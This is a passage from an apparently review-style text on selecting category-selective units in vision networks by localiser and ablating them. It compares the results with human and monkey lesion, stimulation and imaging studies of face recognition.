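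Labels may not be essential either. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*) found dissociable deficits in a network trained only to tell views of one image from views of others, though they too had to add a classifier to measure recognition. Both of these studies chose units by their responses, so neither repeats the search for units by the damage their removal causes in a network without two assigned tasks. So far, the double dissociation between identifying people and categorising objects has been shown only in networks trained to do both.

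## Finding units by their responses, then silencing them

A network that has never had to name a person still responds to photographs of faces. Researchers can therefore choose units by their responses, instead of by the damage they cause, and silence them afterwards:

1. Show the network a localiser, which is a fixed set of images from several categories, and record every unit's output.
2. Select the units that respond reliably more strongly to one category than to the others.
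3. Check on new images that these units keep their preference.
4. Silence them together and measure accuracy on every class, using images from outside the localiser.

Brain-imaging researchers find face regions in a similar way, by comparing a person's responses to faces and to objects. In a network, selection is quick because it takes one pass through the localiser instead of an ablation for every unit. It is also independent of the effect of silencing the units, so silencing them may harm nothing. When researchers instead choose filters because silencing them harms face recognition, some harm to face recognition is almost certain.

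### Selecting units with a statistical contrast

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used a localiser with 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five categories, after correcting for the number of units. They selected body, scene and word units by the same rule, so no unit could belong to two groups.

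Each comparison was a t-test. For two categories with n images each, mean responses m₁ and m₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

Because t grows with the number of images, a large localiser can make a small preference significant. With 288 images per category and equal spreads, a t of 3 corresponds to a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The face-selective units had an average t of 9.29, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the responses were normally distributed, a random non-face image would still excite such a unit more than a random face would about 30 per cent of the time.

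Prince and colleagues also tried a rule from brain imaging, which requires a unit's mean response to its preferred category to be at least twice its mean response to each other category. A unit that outputs about 10 for faces and about 9 for everything else, with little variation, would pass the t-test but fail this rule. In practice, the two rules selected units with very similar average responses to new images.

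They counted every position in a convolutional channel as a separate unit, so their results for the fully connected layers, which have no positions, are easier to compare with other studies.

### Four lesions in a network trained without labels

The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs, without their labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. The method makes two distorted copies of each photograph and trains the network to produce the same list of numbers for both, while keeping the numbers in the list as independent of each other as possible. Nothing in this training singles out faces or any other category.

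Such a network does not output class labels, so Prince and colleagues froze it and trained a readout on its last layer to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They penalised large weights, which left 85.4 per cent of the readout's weights close to zero, so each class depended on relatively few units. Top-5 accuracy was 61.5 per cent, about one percentage point lower than without the penalty. They then set the outputs of one group of selective units to zero in all seven layers with rectifiers and measured accuracy again, without retraining the network or the readout.

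| Units silenced | Classes among the worst affected |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Places, large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

They used half of each class's validation images to find the ten worst-affected classes and the other half to measure the losses, so that the same images weren't used for both. Silencing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy on their ten classes by an average of 53.2 points. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points, so these classes were not simply easy to disrupt. The other groups showed similar patterns, so the results form a set of double dissociations.

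The loss of 53.2 points describes only the most affected 1 per cent of classes. Comparing the lesions' effects across all classes avoids that selection. The correlation between these effects was −0.21 for the face and scene lesions, −0.08 for the face and word lesions, and 0.02 on average over all pairs. If each lesion had mainly harmed the classes that were easiest to disrupt, these correlations would have been strongly positive.

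The lesions were large, so the experiment does not show that any single unit is necessary. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7 per cent of the units were selective for one of the four categories, so the group for each category averaged about 9 per cent of that layer. The researchers silenced units in six other layers at the same time. The results held with an ordinary readout as well as with the penalized one, which could have exaggerated the dissociations by making each class depend on fewer units.

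### Dog breeds, seat belts and the name "face unit"

This experiment tested which ImageNet classes the network recognises using its face-selective units, and they included several breeds of dog. It could not test whether the network uses those units to recognise human faces, because ImageNet has no class for them.

The localiser may be partly responsible. Its objects were all cars and guitars, and it had no animal category. A unit that responded equally to human and dog faces would have passed all five comparisons, as would a unit that responded to any rounded shape with two dark spots near the top. Adding dogs to the localiser would separate units that prefer human faces from units that respond to faces of any kind.

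Seat belts do not have faces, so they need a different explanation. Photographs of seat belts and cradles often include people, and the network apparently uses the person as evidence for the object. This is a sensible way to label ImageNet photographs, but it would fail on a seat belt in an empty car. One could test this explanation by dividing the seat-belt photographs into those with and without a visible face. If the units detect faces, silencing them should reduce accuracy much more on the photographs with faces.

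"Face-selective" is therefore a fair description of how these units respond, as long as the localiser is named too. "Face unit" is riskier because it suggests that their function is to recognise faces. The lesion supports the claim that the network needs these units to recognise some dogs and some objects that tend to appear with people. Like the wheel unit in AlexNet, they seem to represent a visual feature that several classes share.

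The word-selective units raise the same problem. Dust jackets usually have writing on them, but insects don't. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain too little text for the network to develop units devoted to it, and that insects and letters both consist of thin lines. If so, "thin-line unit" might be a better name, and pictures of twigs or wire would be a good way to test this.

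### How well responses predicted the damage

Prince and colleagues expected a lesion to reduce accuracy more on classes whose images had strongly excited the silenced units. For each lesion, they correlated the units' average response to each of the 1,000 classes with the change in accuracy on that class. The mean correlation was −0.57, so stronger responses went with larger losses. It was −0.54 when they silenced only the top 1 per cent of face-selective units in each layer, and −0.60 when they silenced face-selective units in the first fully connected layer alone. The result therefore does not depend on counting positions in a channel as separate units.

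Responses accounted for about a third of the variation in damage across classes (0.57² ≈ 0.32). This is a much closer relationship than the one at the centre of the dispute over selective units, between a single unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop that silencing it causes in any class. However, the two figures measure different things, because the earlier studies examined which units matter most, whereas this one examined which classes a given group of units matters to. Silencing a whole group also leaves fewer similar units to compensate for the loss.

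Part of the correlation may come from replacing the outputs with zero. If a unit's average output is 3 for seat belts and 0.1 for lorries, setting it to zero typically causes a much larger change for seat belts. Mean ablation replaces the output with the unit's overall mean instead. If that mean is 1, the output would typically fall by 2 for seat belts and rise by 0.9 for lorries. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show whether the network also uses low responses, as when the absence of a face counts as evidence for a lorry.

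As a control, Prince and colleagues silenced random groups with the same number of units in each layer. Accuracy then fell by similar amounts across classes, and the correlation with responses was close to zero. This shows that the damage depends on which units the lesion removes, but not that faces, bodies, scenes and words are special. A large random group includes units with many different preferences, so its average response is much the same for every class and poorly predicts which classes will lose accuracy. A stricter control would select units that respond alike to some arbitrary set of images, such as pictures of round red things. Silencing those units might produce an equally selective deficit.

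### Face-selective units before any training

In AlexNets with random weights, Baek and colleagues found that an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded more to faces than to other images. They used a threshold of p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, so chance should account for about 22 of these units but not the other 230 or so.

Brightness does not explain why units in the random networks responded selectively to faces, because the researchers had matched the categories for luminance, contrast, size and position. The units also responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept the texture of a face but not its arrangement. The random networks also had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including a flower called the gazania. A class tended to have more of these units when its images produced activity similar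 to one another's in the random layer (r = 0.585). Several layers of random filters are apparently enough to produce a preference for objects with a simple, consistent shape.

Baek and colleagues tested function by training a classifier to detect faces from the units' responses, without silencing any units. In one network, a classifier using only the 465 face-selective units did about as well as one using the whole layer. But units selective for other things, such as flowers and chairs, also contained enough information for a classifier to detect faces.

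Prince and colleagues ran their own localiser on an untrained AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 14.6 per cent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7 per cent after training. The average t was 6.6 (roughly 0.5 standard deviations) before training and 13.4 (roughly 1.1) after. The preferences carried over to a second set of images, in colour and with more varied objects, in the trained network but not in the untrained one.

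Baek and colleagues had found that untrained units still preferred faces when tested on four new sets of faces, some of them in colour. The choice of comparison images may explain the disagreement. An untrained unit that happens to respond more to faces than to cars and guitars may do the same for new faces, but lose its preference when the comparison includes many other kinds of object. The two studies also disagree about training. Baek and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet training weakened face selectivity, and that adding more faces to the training images strengthened it but left fewer selective units. The studies used different training methods, layers and thresholds, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

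The first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, so a researcher who relied on the t-test alone would have found nearly 600 category-selective units in a network that had learned nothing. Testing the units' preferences on new images would have exposed most of the problem. Even if a preference holds for new images, only silencing the units can show whether the network uses them.

### Emotion, number and personal identity

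Localisers can also pick out units for distinctions that a network was never trained to make. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, used two collections of photographs, IAPS and NAPS, that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. They looked for channels in an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 that responded most strongly to the same category in both collections. These channels were more common in the later layers of the trained network than in a network with random weights.

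They then replaced the network's output layer with one trained to separate, for example, unpleasant pictures from all others, and set the matching channels to zero one layer at a time. The table gives the results for the layers where this reduced performance most. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of pictures labelled unpleasant that are unpleasant) and R is recall (the share of unpleasant pictures that get the label).

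| Emotion | F1 on IAPS, before and after | F1 on NAPS, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.70, 0.56 | 0.70, 0.49 |
| Neutral | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.63, 0.25 |
| Unpleasant | 0.62, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.41 |

Silencing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. Increasing the gain of the selective channels, so that each responded more strongly to the same input, improved performance by up to 11 per cent. That figure is slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues report the best gain setting for each layer.

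The damaged network may still have had the information, even though its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.13. If a third of the pictures were unpleasant, tossing a coin would give an F1 of 0.4, and calling every picture unpleasant would give 0.5. An F1 well below both suggests that the damaged network hardly ever answered "unpleasant". As with the ski resorts, adding a constant to the network's score for that answer would show how much information was left.

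Liu and colleagues compared silencing each group of channels with silencing random channels, rather than the channels for other emotions. Their results are therefore evidence that each group matters for recognising its emotion, but not that silencing it impairs recognition of that emotion alone. The channels may also represent the subjects of the photographs rather than emotion. Unpleasant photographs tend to show particular things, such as wounds and snakes, and an object-recognition network could separate many of them from other photographs by subject alone. Testing the channels on pictures of the same subjects that people rated differently would help to distinguish a response to emotion from a response to subject.

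They also cite evidence that units selective for number develop in networks trained only on ImageNet. That evidence concerns the units' responses, but a lesion test would be simple to design. A researcher could train a readout to report the number of dots in a picture, silence the units that prefer five dots, and check whether errors increase more for five dots than for two or nine.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 trained on faces. Some units responded to one celebrity, others to several. A classifier could identify people from the responses of these units, but not from the responses of units that were not selective for identity.

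Yet the network still performed well without them. Silencing all the single-identity units did about as much harm as silencing a random 10 per cent of all units. Silencing the multiple-identity units did even less harm, and silencing both groups was about as harmful as silencing a random 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity-selective units are critical and also suggest that the two groups can compensate for each other.

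The comparison with random units is informative only if we know how large the groups are. If single-identity units made up 10 per cent of the network, they would be no more important than any others, but if they made up 2 per cent, each would matter about as much as five ordinary units. The experiment also measured accuracy over all 50 people together. A more specific test would be to silence only the units that respond to one celebrity and see whether the network fails on that person but still recognises the other 49.

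### Units laid out on a sheet

In an ordinary network, a unit's position in its layer is arbitrary, and the units that respond to faces are scattered. In the brain, neurons that respond to faces cluster together, which is one reason a small injury can affect some abilities and spare others. Topographic networks imitate this clustering by giving each unit a position on a two-dimensional sheet. Some penalise long connections during training. Others penalise differences between the responses of neighbouring units, which has a similar effect and takes less computation.

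Topo-Omni, the model that AlKhamissi and colleagues present in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, takes the second approach. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that handles images, sound and text, and placed the units from all its layers on one sheet. For each pair of nearby units, let r be the correlation between their responses and d their closeness, calculated as 1/(1 + distance). The penalty is

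L = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

The penalty is zero when similarity rises exactly in step with closeness. Training on 4,364 videos with this penalty and a second loss, which kept the model's answers close to the original's, produced patches of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words. The preference for faces was reliable but modest, with a d′ of 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation.

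To suppress the face patch, AlKhamissi and colleagues took the most face-selective 10 per cent of its units in the part of the model that processes images. For each unit, they calculated the mean response to faces minus the mean response to the other categories, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the unit's output on every image. For example, if a unit averaged 5 for faces and 3 for the other categories, its output would drop by the same multiple of 2 on every image. The output still varies with the image, so this method shifts the unit's activity rather than ablating it in the strict sense, which would mean setting its output to zero.

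Accuracy at identifying faces fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. If the model had to choose among these four categories, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the model must have been biased against the answer "face". This is what one would expect after pushing the units away from their usual response to faces. Replacing their outputs with a constant would better test whether the model had lost the information needed to identify faces.

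AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, adding the difference instead of subtracting it. When they drove 15 per cent of the face-selective units this way, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the units for bodies, scenes or objects had similar but much weaker effects. They conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. "Sufficient" here means that driving these units is enough to produce the answer while the rest of the model is working, not that the model could recognise faces with these units alone.

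Suppressing the other patches reduced face identification only modestly. A double dissociation also requires that suppressing the body units makes the model fail on bodies. Driving those units had weak effects, so suppressing them might do little to the model's performance on any category.

It is also unclear what the layout contributes to the deficit. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a second version on the same videos without the penalty. It had about as many selective units, and their preferences were about as strong, but they were scattered across the sheet. They compared the two versions' responses and clustering but did not report suppressing units in the scattered one. The AlexNet that Prince and colleagues lesioned had no layout, yet its deficits were highly selective, so clustering is evidently not required for a selective deficit.

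The layout does allow another experiment, in which a researcher silences every unit within a given distance of the centre of the face patch, including units with no preference for faces. A stroke similarly damages neighbouring neurons regardless of what they respond to. The deficit would probably be less selective than one from silencing only units chosen for their responses, and the size of the difference would show how cleanly the sheet separates its functions.

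### Experts and the images they receive

Mixture-of-experts networks are already divided into subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each image to only a few of them. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) tested whether the images an expert receives describe what it does. They trained convolutional networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which processed each image. They then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert, and recorded which images produced the strongest output from each.

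The two measures often gave different results. In the four-expert network, how closely an image was related to animals best predicted the router's preference for one expert, but that expert's own output depended more on fine-grained patterns and on repetitive or spiky shapes. Another expert seemed to prefer deer when the test images came from ten familiar classes, but images of 1,854 kinds of object showed that it preferred grainy textures. The narrow set had misled the researchers, just as a localiser without animals can hide a response to dogs.

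Tangtartharakul and Storrs did not silence any experts, but their results suggest what to expect. Silencing an expert can change the answer only for images that the router sends to it, so routing limits which classes can be affected. The damage then depends on how much the expert contributes and whether the other chosen expert can compensate. The experts were about equally good at separating most pairs of categories, so the damage might be smaller than the routing suggests.

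The researcher would also have to decide how to handle the images that the router would have sent to the silenced expert. Setting that expert's output to zero leaves each of those images with one expert instead of two, and measures what the silenced expert contributed. Sending the images to the router's next choice tests whether another expert can replace it.

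## How the results compare with brain lesion, stimulation and imaging studies

The localiser that picks out face-selective units in a network came from brain imaging. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. In 12 of the 15 people they scanned, an area of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active when the person looked at faces than at common objects.

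They then ran new tests on each person's own face area. In five people it responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions, and more to photographs of faces than of houses. In another five it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, including when people had to match successive pictures. The comparison with hands is the most informative, because hands are also human body parts and matching them also requires fine distinctions. Defining the area with one set of images and testing it with others avoids the circularity that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later criticised.

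As in networks, imaging results depend partly on the comparison images. In *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997) found that pictures of flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain when the other pictures were of meaningless shapes, but not when they were of objects. Only a smaller region, mostly on the right, responded specifically to faces. Later scans showed that the right face area responds more to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts, so the argument over fine distinctions continued.

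These scans all measure response selectivity. To find out whether people need the face area to recognise faces, researchers have to study what happens when it is damaged or disrupted.

### Losing faces and losing objects

Prosopagnosia usually follows damage to the underside of the temporal lobe on both sides, though damage on the right alone can be enough, according to Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann's *What is special about face recognition?* (1997). Their subject, CK, had severe difficulty recognising objects and reading after a head injury, but his recognition of faces seemed intact. His eyesight was sharp, and he could draw the parts of objects he could not identify.

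In 19 experiments, Moscovitch and colleagues compared CK with at least 12 other people. He did as well as they did on upright faces, including disguised, blurred or otherwise degraded faces, caricatures and cartoons. When a picture showed a face made up of objects, he saw the face but, unlike the others, rarely noticed the objects. He did far worse than they did when a face was upside down or broken into pieces, or when its top and bottom halves were out of line.

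Moscovitch and colleagues conclude that people normally recognise faces with two systems. The first processes an upright face as a whole, and CK still had it. The second recognises objects by their parts, and people also use it for faces that the first cannot process. CK had lost the second system, which would explain why he recognised inverted faces so poorly.

CK, who lost the ability to recognise objects but not faces, forms a double dissociation with patients who have prosopagnosia. If faces were just harder to tell apart than objects, no one should show CK's pattern. A general difficulty with fine distinctions does not explain the dissociation either, because some patients who cannot recognise faces can still tell individual cars, sheep or pairs of glasses apart, while others have trouble with cows or glasses but not with faces. The matter is less settled for people who have had trouble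 with faces all their lives without any brain damage. *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017) reviews those cases and describes a longstanding controversy over whether one system or several recognise different kinds of thing.

The double dissociation between face and object filters in a VGG-16 broadly resembles these cases. Testing the network on inverted faces would allow a closer comparison. If it separates face and object processing as Moscovitch and colleagues think people do, silencing its object filters should impair recognition of upright faces only slightly and of inverted faces much more.

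### Disturbing one region for a moment

Lesion studies depend on finding patients like CK, but transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) lets researchers choose where and when to intervene. A coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disrupt activity in the cortex beneath it. The fusiform face area lies too deep to target this way, so researchers usually target the occipital face area, a face-selective region nearer the surface.

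In *Triple dissociation of faces, bodies, and objects in extrastriate cortex* (2009), Pitcher, Charles and colleagues used fMRI to locate three neighbouring regions on the right side of the brain, then stimulated them while people told similar pictures apart.

| Region stimulated | Faces | Bodies | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Extrastriate body area | No clear change | Worse | No clear change |
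| Lateral occipital area | No clear change | No clear change | Worse |

This magnetic stimulation experiment is the closest equivalent in humans to silencing groups of units chosen with a localiser. A general disturbance, such as coil noise or scalp twitching, should have affected all three categories wherever the coil was placed.

The selectivity also depends on timing. Pitcher, Goldhaber and colleagues (2012) stimulated the face and body areas at different times after a picture appeared. At 100 to 110 milliseconds, stimulation impaired only the category that each area prefers, but almost immediately after the picture appeared, it impaired performance regardless of category. A unit in a feedforward network computes its output only once per image, so it cannot change from general-purpose to specialised while processing that image. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in recurrent networks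 at successive time steps and found that it can change over time.

The result also depends on the task. *Beyond simple dissociations and functional selectivity* reviews evidence that people can tell faces from objects without the occipital face area but seem to need it to judge identity or emotion.

### Silencing a millimetre of monkey cortex

Experiments on monkeys can target individual patches of cortex. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) trained two macaques to report whether a computer-generated face was male or female. They recorded from 353 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, and found a cluster of about 3 by 4 millimetres where neurons responded much more strongly to faces than to other images. They then used a virus to make neurons in and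 around the cluster sensitive to light, so that a 200-millisecond laser pulse could suppress neurons in a region about 1 millimetre across.

The light typically removed only a third of the spikes evoked by a picture. At 17 face-selective sites, it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and only for faces on the opposite side of the animal's field of view. At 23 other sites, it suppressed neurons just as strongly but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Finding a significant effect in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differ, but across all 40 sessions, accuracy tended to fall more when the site was more face-selective (r = −0.46).

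Afraz and colleagues repeated the experiment with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons over a region about 3 millimetres across. Injections into the face cluster lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and injections at least 2 millimetres away had no detectable effect.

They also checked whether the monkeys had merely begun to favour one answer. The light lowered d′ by 0.19 and did not detectably change bias, so the monkeys had lost some of their ability to tell the faces apart. Several of the network studies report no such check, although it is much easier to do in a network.

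However, the monkeys did only one task, judging the sex of a face. The experiment shows that this task depends more on the face cluster than on the cortex around it, but it does not show that the cluster matters only for faces. Afraz and colleagues think the cluster probably also helps distinguish other objects.

Rajalingham and DiCarlo addressed part of this gap in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT* (2019). They used muscimol to silence small patches of inferior temporal cortex, not just face clusters, while monkeys performed several object discriminations mixed together. Silencing each patch produced its own pattern of deficits, in effect a short damage profile. Nearby patches had similar profiles, and how well a patch's neurons distinguished two objects predicted how much silencing the patch impaired that discrimination.

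### How the deficits compare

| | VGG-16 trained on faces and objects | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Size of deficit | Face accuracy fell by two-thirds | 2.0 to 5.5 points in monkeys, severe in some patients |
| Spread to other categories | Much less damage to objects | Little in the clearest patients and in the 2009 TMS study |
| Depth | Separation from the sixth convolutional layer, greatest in the last | Separation in high-level regions |
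| Redundancy | About 30 per cent of faces still recognised | Prosopagnosia usually follows damage on both sides |
| Recovery | Full, after retraining | Limited in most of the children reviewed by Liu and Behrmann |

Much of the large difference in size comes from the tests. The monkeys chose between two answers and were right on 85 to 95 per cent of trials. An animal at 90 per cent is 40 points above guessing, so a loss of 2.0 points is 5 per cent of that margin and a loss of 5.5 points is 14 per cent. The network had to pick one person out of 1,714, so a much smaller disturbance could make it wrong. Silencing the same filters would probably reduce accuracy far less in a network that only had to sort faces into male and female.

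The interventions also differed in how much they removed. A circle 1 millimetre across covers about 7 per cent of a 3-by-4-millimetre cluster. If the light removed a third of the evoked spikes there, it removed about 2 per cent of the cluster's response, in one hemisphere only. Dobs and colleagues completely silenced the top fifth of a layer's filters at every position in the image. A researcher could imitate the monkey experiment by multiplying the outputs of a small share of the face filters by two-thirds, in one half of the map.

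Ablation can also remove a network's filters wherever they are, whereas light, drugs and strokes affect neurons that lie close together. If face neurons are mixed with others, silencing a patch of cortex will harm several functions at once and miss face neurons elsewhere. Injuries can also cut nerve fibres that connect healthy regions through the damaged area. A selective deficit is therefore somewhat more surprising in a patient than in a network, where the researcher chose the units for their selectivity or for the damage their loss causes.

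In both brains and networks, damage early in the pathway tends to do more harm. Afraz and colleagues note that removing a whole ridge of inferior temporal cortex lowers monkeys' performance by only about 10 to 15 per cent, less than inactivating early visual areas does. This may be because early areas supply everything that follows, or because the tests in those older studies were too easy to require inferior temporal cortex. *Object recognition in primates* points out that large lesions on both sides of the brain considerably impair fine discriminations, but that animals without a similar pathway can still recognise objects coarsely enough to spot prey or a predator.

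The brain has more ways to work around damage than a VGG-16 does. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite side of the visual field, but *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception* (Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly all the receptive fields it describes in face-selective regions overlap the centre of gaze. Someone who loses the region on one side can therefore look straight at a face and use the region on the other side. Connections in the brain can also skip a stage. *Beyond simple dissociations and functional selectivity* suggests that the fusiform face area may receive direct input from several other areas, which would explain why people can detect faces without the occipital face area. In a VGG-16 every signal must pass through every layer, so a ResNet, which has skip connections, would be a better model of this kind of damage.

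The methods differ in how much time the brain has to adapt. Researchers often test patients long after an injury, when the rest of the brain has had time to adapt, so patients resemble a network retrained after ablation. In the monkey experiment, the light was on for only a fifth of a second, on a random half of the trials, which left no time for reorganisation. Brief silencing is therefore the fairest comparison for ablation without retraining. Afraz and colleagues suggest that adaptation could hide some effects in patients, such as a deficit on only one side of the visual field.

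### From a deficit to a function

Lesion studies of brains and ablation studies of networks both infer that a part normally helps to perform a function if losing that part impairs it. This inference assumes that the undamaged parts go on working as before, which Farah called the locality assumption and objected to in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994). In a brain whose parts constantly influence one another, damage in one place changes what happens elsewhere, so a patient's behaviour may reveal little about what the missing part did.

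Farah gives the example of some patients with prosopagnosia who cannot name a familiar face, yet learn to pair it with the correct name faster than with a wrong one. Farah and her co-workers produced the same pattern by damaging the face units of a small network that had no part for awareness. The damaged network retained enough information to relearn the name quickly, but not enough to name the face. The pattern in patients therefore need not mean, as it seems to, that the brain recognises faces in one place and becomes aware of them in another, and that the injury has cut the connection.

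The locality assumption partly holds in a feedforward network because silencing a unit cannot change earlier layers or other units in the same layer. It can still produce abnormal activity in later layers, but a researcher can measure this by recording those layers before and after silencing the unit.

Plaut questioned whether double dissociations imply separate modules in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). His network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some connections turned the letters into a rough meaning, which a set of "clean-up" units then pulled towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used both parts for both kinds of word. It relied more on the clean-up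 units for concrete words because those words had richer meanings, which allowed the units to help more.

Plaut also found that lesions of the same size and location could have quite different effects, depending on which connections were randomly removed. Two patients could therefore show opposite deficits by chance. Researchers cannot check this by repeating a patient's brain damage, but they can make a hundred random lesions in a network and report how often each pattern of deficits occurs.

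One reply is that Plaut's double dissociation correctly showed that the two parts of the network contributed differently to the two kinds of word, but that it would be a mistake to call one part "the concrete-word module". Bullinaria and Chater replied differently in the same year. In their simulations, double dissociations without modules came mostly from networks so small that single units had a large effect, and they expected these dissociations to disappear in larger networks.

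Plaut's explanation fits the face and object filters less well than it fits his own network. He damaged two different stages of processing, whereas Dobs and colleagues silenced two sets of filters in the same layer. A difference between early and late stages therefore cannot explain why silencing one set impairs face recognition and silencing the other impairs object recognition. The sets could still differ in another way, such as the level of detail they represent, and the result for random tasks does not exclude that.

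Jonas and Kording tested the inference on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and about as many kept all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

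A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed, out of the three games, performs some small step, such as part of an addition, that the other two happened not to need. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researcher would be right that the game needs the transistor, but the name is wrong because a fourth game might need it too.

The chip is arguably an unfair comparison. Its designers meant it to run any program, so its parts have no reason to correspond to particular games, whereas training adjusts a network's filters to improve its answers about particular categories. Testing three games and recording only whether each one starts also gives much weaker evidence than measuring the damage across 1,000 classes. But the same mistake is easy to make in a network. If the only test had been reading signs, the "word-selective" units would have looked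 like a word module, even though their loss impaired recognition of insects.

### Predictions from networks to brains

If networks and brains divide up their work for similar reasons, a result in one should sometimes predict a result in the other. The best-known candidate for such a prediction involves food. In March 2022, Dobs and colleagues reported that food and object filters separate in a network. That August, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher reported a strong response to food in human visual cortex. They broke down brain scans of people looking at thousands of everyday photographs into a few components, without specifying any categories. The main components matched the known preferences for faces, places, bodies and words, except for one that responded to food. Two other groups published similar findings within about six months.

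This is less impressive than it sounds because the idea was not new. Imaging studies had compared food with other pictures for years, including one in 2018 that compared food and faces in the fusiform gyrus. The three later groups all used the same scans, from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and they analyzed brain responses, which do not show that damage to these areas would impair recognition of food. Dobs and colleagues also chose food themselves instead of using a network to select it from a long list, and they found some separation for cars, for which the brain apparently has no region. One match for food and one probable mismatch for cars are not enough to judge the method.

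Brain research now provides a list of categories that makes a better test possible. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses to photographs, then checked which visual concepts each simulated voxel responded to most strongly. Across the visual areas they modelled, the most voxels responded best to faces, bodies, text and food, and they found no evidence of voxels devoted to any of thousands of other concepts. One could run the search for separate filters on 50 categories and see whether these four rank highest.

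A bolder test is to let a network choose where to stimulate a brain. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a topographic network, whose units lie on a sheet with similar ones close together. They proceeded as follows:

1. Record a monkey's responses to 4,000 images with a grid of electrodes in inferior temporal cortex, and find the place on the network's sheet where a simulated grid responds most similarly.
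2. Simulate electrical stimulation at each matching point, and predict how it will bias the choice between two images.
3. Stimulate the real electrodes with the largest predicted effects while the monkey makes the same choices.

The simulation increases each unit's activity by

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ)

where d is the distance from the electrode, f is the pulse rate, γ converts pulse rate into firing rate, r_base is 30 spikes per second and r_max is 200. The constant λ grows with the current, and at a distance of λ the effect is 37 per cent of its peak.

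In the first experiment, with two monkeys, predicted effects correlated with real ones (r = 0.53), but stimulation did not significantly shift the animals' choices in the intended direction overall. In the second, stimulation did shift choices in that direction (p = 0.043), but predicted and real effects were barely correlated across sites (r = 0.09). The second experiment included only one monkey because the signal from the other's electrodes had deteriorated too far. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment showed both the correlation and the overall shift, and that they had no time to compare the chosen sites with random ones. The evidence therefore does not yet fully support the paper's title, though the correlation in the first experiment is encouraging.

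Mehrer and colleagues also simulated an effect seen in a surgical patient with epilepsy, who had 188 electrodes on the surface of the brain, some of them over a face-selective region. When doctors passed current through those electrodes, the patient saw faces superimposed on whatever else was in view. Mehrer and colleagues stimulated a face-selective site in their network and used an image generator to turn the resulting activity back into a picture, in which a cat's tail became a second face. The pictures are only suggestive, because the generator may fill in familiar shapes when it receives unusual activity. However, stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably produce the same effect.

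Researchers usually compare networks and brains without intervening on either. They fit a weighted sum of a network's units to the brain's responses and count a good prediction as evidence that the two are alike. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, showed how little this can reveal about function. They predicted the average response of one person's fusiform face area from a fully connected layer of an AlexNet, first allowing positive and negative weights on all the units, then allowing only positive weights and pushing most of them to zero.

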